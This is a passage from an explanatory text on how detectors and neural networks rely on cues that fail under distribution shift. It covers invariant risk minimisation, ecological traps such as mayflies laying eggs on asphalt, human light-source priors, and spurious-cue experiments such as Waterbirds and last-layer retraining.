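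The hint may be faint. Suppose half of the photographs in each country show cows, and grass appears in 5% of the photographs without cows. A photograph with grass then has a 94% chance of showing a cow in the first country and a 95% chance in the second. The difference is clearer among photographs without grass, where the chance of a cow is 17% in the first country and 10% in the second.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example in which the stable cue is also the causal one. Cue A causes the target Y, and Y causes cue B:

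Y = A + noise, B = Y + noise.

A and the noise in Y each have variance 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in B always has variance 1. The best coefficient for predicting Y from A alone is 1 in both environments. For B alone, it is 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second. B is the better predictor, so ordinary training on both cues gives it more than 90% of the weight. If something later interferes with B, the resulting predictions can be wrong by any amount, while a rule that uses only A is unaffected.

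Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns this into a training objective. Split the detector into a part Φ, which turns the input into features, and a part w, which turns the features into an answer. Write Rᵉ for the average loss in training environment e. The objective is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best possible choice for Φ in every environment separately.

Grass would fail the condition, because the best way to use it differs between the two countries. The exact problem is hard to solve, so in practice Φ produces the whole answer, and w is just a number that multiplies it, fixed at 1. Training then minimises

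Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + k · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

If scaling the detector's output slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the detector incurs a penalty. The constant k sets the penalty's weight.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied when invariant risk minimization (IRM) removes the unstable cues. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and d others have a relation that varies between environments. If the detector is linear, IRM is guaranteed to find the right solution only when there are more than d training environments.

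An example with two unstable cues and two environments shows why. Let the cues be grass and blue sky, equally noisy, and score each by how much higher its average value is with a cow than without. Suppose grass scores 1 and sky 2 in the first environment, and grass 2 and sky 1 in the second. Neither cue is stable, but their sum scores 3 in both environments, so a detector that adds them passes the test. It also makes fewer training errors than a detector that uses only the stable features, so it does better on the objective. In an environment where both cues score −1, the sum will be lower on average with a cow than without. A third training environment in which both cues scored 1 would have exposed the problem, since the sum there is 2. But photographs may have many unstable cues, and few developers have that many environments.

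For non-linear detectors the result is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that uses only the stable features on inputs close to the training environments and all the features on inputs further away. Almost no training examples are that far away, so the penalty is tiny. In an environment far enough from those in training, this detector behaves like an ordinarily trained one on nearly every input, and it is nearly always wrong if the relationship between the unstable features and the target has reversed there. The proof shows that such a detector can score well on the IRM objective, often slightly better than one that uses only the stable features. It doesn't show that training would find this detector, but it removes the guarantee that was the reason for using IRM. Training environments that covered the whole range of possible conditions would restore the guarantee, but ordinary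 training should then do just as well.

Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, finds a similar limit for changes that don't affect the right answer, such as a different stain on a tissue slide. One way to prepare a detector for them is to penalise it during training for responding to certain changes in its input. In a linear model, if the penalty misses a direction in which inputs later move, some unwanted response remains however strong the penalty is. Penalising all directions equally avoids this gap, but in the same model it does so by making the detector less responsive to everything, including informative cues.

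Experiments gave little sign that invariance methods helped in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) trained 45,900 networks on seven collections of images, each time holding back one environment for testing. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%, and none of the eight special methods beat ordinary training by more than a point. On one collection, in which a digit's colour was a misleading cue, IRM scored 70.2% against 58.5% for ordinary training, but only when the researchers chose its settings using labelled examples from the test environment. When they used the training environments to choose settings, both methods scored about 52%.

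Later work is mixed. *ERM++* (2023), a better-tuned form of ordinary training, outperformed earlier methods. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) found that most methods did about as well as ordinary training on a harder benchmark, though its own causal method did somewhat better. The method in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) was competitive on average but had the best accuracy in the worst environment, which is closer to what invariance is supposed to provide. The benchmarks may also partly explain these results. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) cites an argument by Salaudeen and colleagues that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their shifts leave the misleading correlations intact.

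### When an unstable cue is worth keeping

Zuo and Wang offer another reason why invariance methods disappoint. Some causes of the target are usually missing from the data, and an unstable cue may be the only source of information about them.

In their main example, the detector predicts Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise. It observes the cause C₂ but not the cause C₁. It also observes X = C₁ − C₂ + noise, which doesn't affect Y but carries information about C₁. For instance, Y could be the length of a hospital stay, C₁ the severity of an infection, C₂ the patient's frailty and X a laboratory reading. All the causes and noises are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

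The best prediction of Y from C₂ alone is C₂ itself. Its mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2, the variance of C₁ plus the variance of the noise in Y. If X is also available, X + C₂ equals C₁ plus noise, and half of that sum is the best estimate of C₁. The prediction becomes C₂ + (X + C₂)/2, and its error falls to 1.5. Suppose a developer fits both rules under these conditions, and the conditions then change.

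| Change | Error using C₂ alone | Error using C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average of C₁ rises by 2 (worse infections) | 6 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to C₁ (more varied infections) | 6 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to X (a worse laboratory) | 2 | 2.5 |

X is most valuable when the unobserved cause shifts, because it is the only cue that reflects the shift. Dropping X is better only when its own link to C₁ deteriorates, and then only if the added noise has a variance above 2. A developer who discards X because its relation to Y is unstable avoids the loss in the last row but incurs much larger losses in the middle two rows.

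A strict search for stable cues would do even worse here. If the average of C₁ differs between the training environments, the relation between Y and C₂ differs too, so no set of observed cues is stable and the method has nothing to predict from. Zuo and Wang found this with two years of hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., treating each day as an environment and predicting rentals from four weather measurements. An older invariance method rejected every cue each time and predicted the average instead. Its mean squared error was 47.4, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression on all four measurements.

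Their alternative is to choose which cues to use separately for each new environment. The method fits a rule for every subset of cues, then learns from the training environments how to predict the best subset from features of the unlabelled inputs, such as the variance of X. On the bike data this reduced the error to 33.8, though a method that also adjusted the weight of every cue from day to day reached 30.4. On census data about income, it improved only very slightly on ordinary regression. The approach can learn to drop a proxy only if the proxy has already failed in some of the training environments.

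It also can't distinguish the last two rows of the table. Noise in C₁ and noise in X both raise the variance of X by 4 and change nothing else that the detector can observe, so the inputs have the same distribution in both cases. But X should be kept in one case and dropped in the other. Zuo and Wang conclude that the developer would need outside knowledge, such as whether the laboratory has changed its equipment.

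### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

Many developers add a second detector that raises an alarm when inputs no longer look like the training data. One way to build it is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as Ben-David and colleagues did with product reviews. If the classifier does much better than guessing on inputs it hasn't seen, the inputs have changed.

An alarm like this can detect covariate shift, and often base-rate shift too, if it examines a whole batch. When the desk-ball detector is used in the spacecraft, each image of a motionless ball looks familiar, so an alarm that checked one image at a time would not go off. But the share of such images has fallen from about 30% to about 0.01%, which counting them would reveal.

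A classifier trained to tell old data from new can also detect a change that doesn't affect the detector. If a new camera prints the date in the corner of every photograph, the classifier can separate old photographs from new ones perfectly, while a cow detector that ignores the corner works as well as before. The result also depends on which differences the classifier can detect. A classifier that compared only broad ranges of the blood marker would find no difference between the odd readings and the even ones.

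No alarm based on inputs can detect a change in the right answers when the inputs stay the same, as with revised diagnostic criteria. Narrower monitoring misses even more changes. For example, the grass detector responds to 17.5% of photographs on the beach, and would respond to the same share inland if 14% of the photographs there showed cows. A developer who tracked only this rate couldn't distinguish the two settings, even though the detector misses 70% of the cows on the beach and would miss 5% inland. An alarm based on the whole photograph would detect the sand, but not whether the sand affected the detector's accuracy.

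*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learners that receive labelled old data and unlabelled new data, and must either produce a detector with low error or reject the new data. Such a learner could reject the readings between 60 and 80, which is sensible when the data don't show whether world A or world B holds. It would have no basis for rejecting new data if the readings looked the same as before and only their meaning had changed, so any guarantee for it still has to assume that some rule works on both the old and the new data.

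A few labels from the new environment can reveal errors that the alarm can't. Among 100 random photographs from the beach, about 50 would show cows, and the detector would have missed about 35 of them. Checking for misses takes much more labeling when the target is rare. If only 1% of the photographs showed cows, someone would have to look through about 10,000 to find 100 cow photographs.

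## Animals and people whose cues come apart from their targets

The theorems show that a detector can fail in a new environment while its inputs look normal, but they don't show how often real detectors fail or whether they recover. Some of the clearest cases come from animals. Their senses evolved to suit one environment, people then changed it, and biologists can measure the results.

### Mayflies on a dry road

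Mayflies grow up in water. The winged adults live only a short time. They mate in swarms, and the females lay their eggs on the surface of a stream or lake. But near Budapest, biologists saw mayflies of six species swarming and laying eggs on a dry asphalt road a few metres from their stream. A female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and none of those laid on asphalt survive.

*Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs En Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) proposed that mayflies mistake dry asphalt for water because both reflect horizontally polarised light. Light waves vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel. In direct sunlight they vibrate equally in all such directions, but in light reflected from a smooth, level surface they vibrate mostly horizontally. Such light is called polarised, and its degree of polarisation is measured from 0% to 100%. People can't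 see this polarisation, but many water insects can, and they use it to find water. Entomologists had generally assumed that mayflies used roads as landmarks for their swarms, and laid eggs on wet roads because these shone like water. Neither assumption explained the eggs on dry roads, since mayflies don't normally lay eggs on landmarks.

On clear evenings, the researchers laid one-by-two-metre sheets of plastic, cloth and foil on the road and changed their order at random. They then counted how many mayflies landed on a ten-centimetre square of each sheet in 30 seconds. The table combines their counts from three evenings for one species, *Rhithrogena semicolorata*. They didn't put out every surface each evening, so the last column compares each surface with the black plastic on the same evenings.

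| Surface | Degree of polarisation | Brightness (foil = 100) | Landings per 100 on black plastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 55% | 23 | 100 |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 15% | 18 | 18 |
| Matt black cloth | 9% | 24 | 4 |
| Shiny white plastic | 8% | 98 | 2 |
| Matt white cloth | 3% | 100 | 1 |
| Shiny aluminium foil | 3% | 100 | 1 |

Brightness can't explain the preference, because the matt black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic and attracted few mayflies. Smell and temperature can't either, since the black and white plastic were the same material and the surfaces didn't differ in temperature. The mayflies ignored the black plastic when the researchers held it upright, so that it polarised light vertically, but the swarm followed it when they kept it level and moved it slowly. The researchers also netted mayflies from above the plastic. Those released on the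 other surfaces flew back to it, while those released on a second black sheet stayed there.

The surfaces that polarised light strongly were also dark and smooth, so the landing counts alone can't show whether the insects were attracted to polarised light or to dark, shiny surfaces. Only the upright sheet separates the two explanations, but it also gave the insects nowhere level to land.

### When the false signal is stronger

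A road can polarise light more strongly than a stream does. Some of the light from a stream has entered the water and come back out vibrating vertically, which weakens the horizontal polarisation. Ripples also make the pattern patchy. Asphalt absorbs the light that enters it, so only the reflection from its surface remains.

A supernormal stimulus is a cue that provokes a stronger response than the natural one, and Kriska and colleagues think asphalt is one for mayflies. They infer this from optical measurements and from the mayflies' response to a surface that polarised light more strongly, because they didn't count landings on the stream and the road side by side. Dry asphalt had a degree of polarisation of about 31%, and a few square metres of black plastic at 55% drew all the mayflies from above the road within several tens of metres.

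We might expect this if mayflies follow a rule like "the more polarised, the better". Such a rule works well among streams, meadows and dry earth, so there would have been little selection for an upper limit. There were some natural exceptions. Kriska and colleagues note that tar pits trapped large numbers of water insects during the Ice Age, probably because tar polarises light in the same way, and that dragonflies have died trying to lay eggs in lakes of crude oil in Kuwait.

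The strength of the false signal affects how much damage it does. Suppose that asphalt makes up a tenth of the surfaces in a valley that mayflies would accept, and that a square metre of it attracts k times as many females as a square metre of water. The share of eggs lost is

0.1k / (0.1k + 0.9).

If asphalt and water are equally attractive, the mayflies lose 10% of their eggs. If asphalt is five times as attractive they lose 36%, and if it is twenty times as attractive they lose 69%, with no more road than before. (These figures are invented.)

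Mayflies can still recognise the stream by the polarised light it reflects, but their false positive rate has risen because the valley now contains dry things, such as the road, that also polarise light. In a spam filter, a false alarm and a miss are separate errors, but a mayfly's false alarm also causes a miss, because a female that lays her eggs on the road has none left for the stream.

### Traps and bad luck

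Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, define an ecological trap as a case in which organisms choose poor habitat because they rely on cues that used to accompany good habitat. An evolutionary trap extends this to any decision, such as what to eat or whom to mate with. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) describe the most severe traps as those in which the worst option produces the cues that once accompanied the best one, and animals can prefer it.

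To tell a trap from bad luck, biologists have to measure both which option animals choose and how it affects their fitness (roughly, how many surviving offspring they leave). In a trap, animals prefer the worse option, or at least fail to avoid it, when a better one is available. If a flood destroys eggs in a good stream, the mother was unlucky, because streams are still the best place for eggs on average. The mayflies on the road easily meet the weaker standard of failing to avoid the worse option, because they laid eggs there with a stream a few metres away. Those eggs die whether or not the mayflies misidentified anything, which philosophers could dispute, as with the frog that snaps at pellets.

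The evidence for the best-known trap is much thinner. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, reported that male jewel beetles in Australia tried to mate with beer bottles. After finding a few beetles doing this by chance, they set out four bottles on open ground. According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), two bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and a total of six males mounted them. None left until the biologists removed them, and one beetle they found held on while ants bit his genitals. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz recalls pieces of many beetles lying around the more attractive bottles.

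Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males responded to the colour of the glass and to light reflecting from small bumps on it. This is plausible because the females are larger than the males and can't fly, so a flying male looks for something big on the ground. But six beetles on four bottles can't show which feature attracted them, or whether they would have chosen a bottle over a female.

Gwynne attributes the males' lack of discrimination to how little an occasional mating mistake harms them, since sperm takes few resources to produce. Females put much more into reproduction, and he has never heard of one making such an error. Selection can therefore leave a male with a mating response that many things trigger, much as it can leave an animal with an alarm that is usually false. Bottles changed the cue and also made mistakes more harmful, because a male that doesn't give up may stay until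 the ants kill him.

Other traps involve light and food. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the low horizon. On an unlit beach, that is over the sea, but lamps behind the beach can lead them inland. *Evolution of the polycrisis* includes among its key examples insects that gather at lamps and seabirds that can't distinguish plankton from floating plastic. It also lists island species that respond naively to introduced predators. These species make the opposite error, because they fail to react to a real danger.

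People also set evolutionary traps to control pests. Robertson et al. (2017) conclude that such traps are effective and can be highly specific to the target species, and suggest improving them by strengthening the animals' preference for the bait.

Nobody can say with much confidence how common traps are. Swearer, Morris and colleagues describe growing evidence of them on land, but found that few studies had tried to identify one in the sea. A count of published cases would be hard to interpret, because people notice a road covered in dead insects more easily than a slightly worse choice of nest site. To show that a nest site is a trap, researchers have to measure both preference and breeding success.

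Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, modelled a species living in connected patches of habitat. In their model, ecological traps did the most harm when they made up much of the habitat, greatly reduced fitness and were highly attractive.

### Where people think the light is

Experimenters can put people in surroundings where a familiar cue misleads them and observe whether they adjust. The usual example is the assumption that light comes from above, which leads people to see shaded discs as bumps or hollows.

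In *Re-learning the light source prior*, Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) showed people shaded discs at many orientations. The orientation each person most often saw as a bump indicated where they assumed the light was, which was roughly overhead. During training, people could also "touch" the discs through a device. The shapes they felt fitted a light 30° to one side of where they had assumed it was, so some discs that looked like bumps now felt like hollows. When people judged the discs by sight alone again, their assumed light had moved in the trained direction, though the researchers describe the shift as slight.

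The training also changed how light or dark people judged the surfaces in a picture of a folded card, which they had never touched. This suggests that they hadn't just memorised an answer for each disc. However, Champion and Adams (2007), in *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, found that similar training shifted the direction people assumed light came from when they judged shapes, but not when they searched for an odd disc among others.

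People may make separate assumptions about the direction of light when judging shape and when judging darkness. In *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception*, Kobayashi, Zavagno and Morikawa (2021) tested 20 people in Japan. They judged shape as if the light were 22° to the left of overhead, but judged which of two surfaces was darker as if it were almost directly above. In Milan, 20 speakers of European languages showed a similar difference, at 15° to the left for shape and about 1° to the right for darkness. The two directions were also uncorrelated across the Japanese participants (r = 0.05), but this is weak evidence because with 20 people the true correlation could easily be as high as 0.4. The difference between the averages is more convincing because it appeared in both countries. Two separate assumptions could still explain the earlier result with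 the folded card if the training had altered both.

In *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010) compared three kinds of training to see which would change the assumption, again using a light shifted by 30°.

- Eleven people looked at the discs with one eye and felt their shapes. Their assumed light had shifted by the first test.
- Another eleven felt the same shapes but also saw them in depth with both eyes. They had more information, yet they showed no significant shift on the first day, and only the last test of the second day differed from where they had started.
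- Ten people felt nothing. They saw the discs in depth only at the moments when someone in the first group had been touching them, and they learned as well as that group.

The researchers argue that people learn when they have to correct themselves. People in the first group would see a bump and then feel a hollow. In the second group, depth vision gave the right answer from the start, so nobody made the mistake that would have shown the old assumption was wrong.

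Fourteen people from the first two groups returned over the following week, and in most tests the shift remained, although they had spent the week under ordinary light. This suggests that they had learned something about the laboratory and kept their old assumption elsewhere. Kerrigan and Adams (2013), in *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts*, trained people with red light from roughly overhead and green light from 10° to one side. The participants learned to judge shapes differently under each colour, and learned more when the two kinds of trial were mixed than when one followed the other. The effects of touch do not always last, however: in *Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local*, which used texture as the cue to depth, touch changed what people saw only temporarily.

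### Chicks lit from below

Chickens seem less adaptable. Hershberger reported in 1970 that chickens raised in cages lit from below interpreted shading the same way as other chickens. Seriès and Seitz (2013) recount in *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* that this was taken as evidence that the assumption of overhead light is innate.

Colombo (2017), in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, argues that the human assumption is too changeable to be innate, if innate means fixed whatever the environment. Besides the training experiments, he cites a study of children aged 4 to 12, in which the direction of light influenced the oldest children more than the youngest, whom it influenced little. One proposed reason is that young children judge light relative to their own bodies, and because babies are carried around and laid down, light doesn't reach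 them from a consistent direction relative to their bodies.

The experiments don't show that people can learn what chickens can't, because the chickens would have had to reverse their assumption completely, whereas people had to shift theirs by 30°. People also received feedback designed to expose their errors, and living in a cage lit from below may not expose a chicken's errors in the same way. But people don't always need feedback to change an assumption. Seriès and Seitz describe their own experiment on the assumption that things move slowly, which makes people misjudge the direction of faint moving lines. One group watched faster lines over five days, without being told whether their answers were right. The illusion weakened and then reversed in this group, but persisted in a group that watched slow lines.

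### Ways of recovering

An animal can learn from a mistake only if it finds out about it in time. A person who touches a disc learns within seconds that it is a hollow. A mayfly lays her eggs before anything goes wrong with them and does not live to lay more, so she has no chance to correct the mistake.

A second cue can prevent the error without any learning. According to Kriska and colleagues, water insects often use polarised light to find a place from a distance, then leave soon after landing if their other senses indicate that it is unsuitable. The mayflies on the road did not leave, and the researchers suggest that the visual signal may have been strong enough to suppress the others. If so, having several cues does not protect against a supernormal one. In people, Colombo describes an experiment in which barely visible shadows were enough to override the assumption that light comes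 from overhead.

A population might recover even if individuals can't, because animals that respond less to the false cue leave more offspring. In *Introduced species as evolutionary traps*, Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues (2005) discuss both evolution and learning as ways native species can adjust to invaders. But evolution takes generations, and Schlaepfer and colleagues warn in their earlier paper that a population may fall below the size it needs to survive before it has adapted. The population may also have little useful variation for selection to act on. A mayfly that ignored polarised light would avoid the road but might not find the stream, so selection would need some mayflies that already used another cue to tell the two apart.

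A network whose weights are fixed after training can't recover in any of these ways unless its developers intervene by collecting new labels, adding another sensor or training a replacement. The animal cases show that a detector can work for a very long time and still fail when something new produces its cue, but they are a poor guide to which cue a network will learn to use. Mayflies evolved to rely on polarised light long before biologists studied them, and biologists can't rerun that history with different cues. Researchers can train a network from the beginning, choosing which cues accompany the target, and then separate those cues from the target.

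## Experiments with planted cues: which proxy a network learns

In most of these experiments, two cues predict the label during training: the intended cue, such as the shape of a handwritten digit, and one the researchers have planted, such as the digit's colour. Because the researchers decide how well each cue predicts the label, they can work out what the best possible rule would do and compare the network with it.

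### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built the best-known experiment of this kind to test invariant risk minimisation. They took greyscale images of handwritten digits and labelled 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They switched a random quarter of the labels, so that even a classifier that recognised every digit would match the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in another, but in only 10% of the test images.

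| Rule or network | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in test |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only, read perfectly | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | 85% | 10% |
| Network, ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network, invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Network, ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ordinary network relied on colour because, when shape and colour disagree in the pooled training data, colour is right more often. No rule that uses only these two cues can beat 85% on that data, so the network's extra 2.4 points must come from memorising individual images. The test shows how badly a network can fail when the planted cue is the better predictor, but it can't show whether networks favour some cues regardless of how well they predict.

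### Birds on the wrong background

In a second standard test, Waterbirds, the intended cue (the bird) predicts the label better than the background does. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the images for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Gulls, puffins, mallards and similar species counted as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The backgrounds showed water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest), and 95% of the training birds of each kind had the matching background. *ExMap* (2024), which uses the same images, lists how many there are for each of the four combinations of bird and background.

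| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The bird always determines the correct label, and the background suggests the wrong one in one image in twenty. Sagawa and colleagues took a network pretrained on a large general collection of photographs and trained it on these images until it classified all 4,795 correctly. On new images it averaged 97.3%, but in the worst of the four groups it scored only 60.0%. The low score has little effect on the average, which weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so misclassifying all of them would lower the average by 1.2 points.

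Misleading cues can also occur naturally in training data. In a set of 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 showed blond men. A network trained on them to recognise blond hair was 94.8% accurate on average but only 41.1% accurate in its worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy was to train on the loss of whichever group was doing worst. This alone raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on the birds but did nothing for the faces, because a network that already fits every training image has no badly fitted group left to improve. Adding a strong penalty on large weights stopped the network from fitting every image, and worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% on the birds and 86.7% on the faces. With ordinary training, the same penalty cut worst-group accuracy on the birds to only 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every image keeps its average loss lowest by fitting the rare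 ones poorly. The remedy also requires knowing the misleading cue and labeling the training images by it.

*Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the bird test in which networks must outline the bird as well as name it. It compared training data in which bird and background matched 50% of the time with data in which they matched 95% of the time. In one network, the share of bird pixels labelled as the wrong kind of bird rose from 5.7% to 12.6%, while the share mistaken for background rose only from 2.6% to 4.0%. The network could still find the bird, but the background affected which kind of bird it identified. Training on the worst group reduced the share labelled as the wrong kind only from 12.6% to 11.7%.

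### Why a network prefers the less reliable cue

One explanation is that networks learn the simpler cue. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When both halves predicted the label perfectly, the network relied entirely on the digit, which can be classified with a much simpler rule, and its worst-group accuracy was 0% once the halves disagreed. But when the digit was right only 99% or 95% of the time, the network also learned a good deal about the vehicles.

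A preference that only breaks ties between equally predictive cues can't explain the bird results, where the background predicts the label less well than the bird does. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate how predictive a cue is from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. They made artificial data with an intended cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right less often. When they amplified the shortcut enough, networks preferred it. They measured excess reliance on the shortcut on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is the reliance of the statistically best rule, and a network in their main illustration scored 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut.

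Their mathematical analysis of a simplified two-layer network describes how a cue's availability trades off against its reliability. Let a be a cue's amplification and μ the average strength with which it points to the right class, in units of its noise. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product aμ. A cue that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less reliable cue once that cue is more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times as amplified as the other. The proof relies on several approximations, so this figure can't be relied on for real networks, but it shows how a modest difference in availability could outweigh a difference in reliability.

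Size is one kind of availability in an image. Hermann and colleagues trained a network on images of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, and the network relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. In images of birds, the background is usually larger than the bird. Networks did better on birds in the wrong setting when the researchers enlarged the birds, removed patches of background or removed the background's colour.

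Training also continues after the network classifies every training example correctly, and this may favour shortcuts. If m is the score for the correct answer minus the score for the wrong one, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which keeps falling as m grows. Training therefore drifts towards the rule that separates the classes by the widest margin. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that this rule can depend mainly on the shortcut even when the stable cue alone could classify every example.

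In an invented example, five of 100 training images have the wrong background. The bird contributes a signal of size 1 and the background one of size 3. Each image also has private details of size 10, such as the exact arrangement of leaves, that no other image shares. A rule that uses only the bird separates the classes by a margin of 1. The rule with the widest possible margin, about 2.2, gives the bird 0.21 points and the background 0.64, and uses the private details to bring every training image's total score to 1. It classifies the five exceptions correctly because it has memorised their leaves. A new waterbird on land has no memorised details, so it scores 0.21 − 0.64 = −0.43, and the rule classifies it as a landbird. Sagawa and colleagues' network showed the same pattern, with perfect training accuracy in every group and 60% accuracy on new images in the worst group.

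Puli and colleagues designed losses that encourage equal margins for all examples, and these reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks. But Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that the preference can survive when training controls the margin, so wide margins can't be the only major cause. They analyse a linear network whose training data fall into clusters, with most of the data in clusters that share the shortcut. The network learns the directions of large clusters first. After training on squared error, and if the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the weight on a cluster's direction is

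w = πm / (σ² + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero and σ² is the average scatter within clusters. With m = 1 and σ² = 0.1, a cluster with 95% of the data gets a weight of 0.90 and one with 5% gets 0.33. With σ² = 0.001 the weights are 1.00 and 0.98, and the imbalance almost disappears. This helps to explain why Hermann and colleagues, whose proof assumes very little scatter, found no bias in linear networks.

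Training settings also affect which cues a network relies on. Barsbey and colleagues found that a large learning rate, which changes the weights more at each training step, reduced reliance on planted cues in a wide range of networks and data sets, including birds and coloured digits. They attribute the effect to exceptions, training examples where the planted cue points to the wrong answer, that the network gets confidently wrong. If so, a large learning rate can't do much when the training data contain no exceptions.

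### Equal in testing, different in use

Two networks trained on the same data with the same procedure can rely on different cues. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many detectors that do equally well on held-out examples but behave differently when deployed.

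They introduce the idea with an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate β − γ, where β is the rate at which each infected person infects others and γ is the rate of recovery. Suppose cases grow by 0.2 a day. That fits β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, and it fits β = 0.5 and γ = 0.3 equally well. In the standard model, the first pair implies that about 94% of people will eventually catch the disease and the second about 68%. No amount of early case data can decide between them. (The numbers here are invented.)

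D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. Their accuracy averaged about 76% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Choosing a copy by its ordinary test score would therefore have been almost the same as choosing at random for performance on pixelated images.

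The theorems about two worlds that look the same concern what any learner could know, whereas this experiment shows that actual training runs do reach different answers. A stress test of one network is therefore only limited evidence about another trained the same way. A developer who retrains a detector has to test it under changed conditions again, even if the training procedure is the same.

### Networks that know the bird but go by the background

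A network that relies on the background to classify birds may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images in which background and bird always matched. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on images that included both matching and mismatched backgrounds. When they replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds.

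The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers extract. Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that the earlier layers had extracted good features but the last layer weighted them badly. They replaced the last layer with a new one trained on a small set of images in which all four groups were equally common, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

| Task | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
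|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Whether two sentences contradict | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On the bird images, this slightly beat training the whole network to do well on the worst group, which reached 91.4% in the same comparison, and it took far less computation. The averages fell because the background helps on images like those in the training set. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that retraining greatly lowers the weight on the neurons that carry the planted cue relative to those that carry the intended one.

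This result is more hopeful than the 60%, but the network had already trained on a large collection of photographs and may have learned much of what it knew about birds from them. Without such pretraining, a network can fail to learn part of the intended cue. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) paired handwritten digits with photographs of objects so that the digit always predicted the label. Retraining the last layer, which can only reweight the features that earlier layers have kept, raised accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12%, well short of the 87.75% reached by a network trained without the planted cue. The affected network could still tell vehicles from animals 96.83% of the time, so it mostly lacked the finer distinctions.

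The method also needs a balanced set of images, which means knowing the misleading cue, and balance may not be enough if the make-up of the groups changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the rare groups between training and test, for instance by using different species of bird. Last-layer retraining did substantially worse on coloured digits altered in this way. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, also examined medical images and concluded that retrained networks remain susceptible to misleading cues. Some preferences also depend on earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the last layer on images with scrambled textures raised the share of decisions that a standard network based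 on shape rather than texture from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images gave a share of 81.4%.

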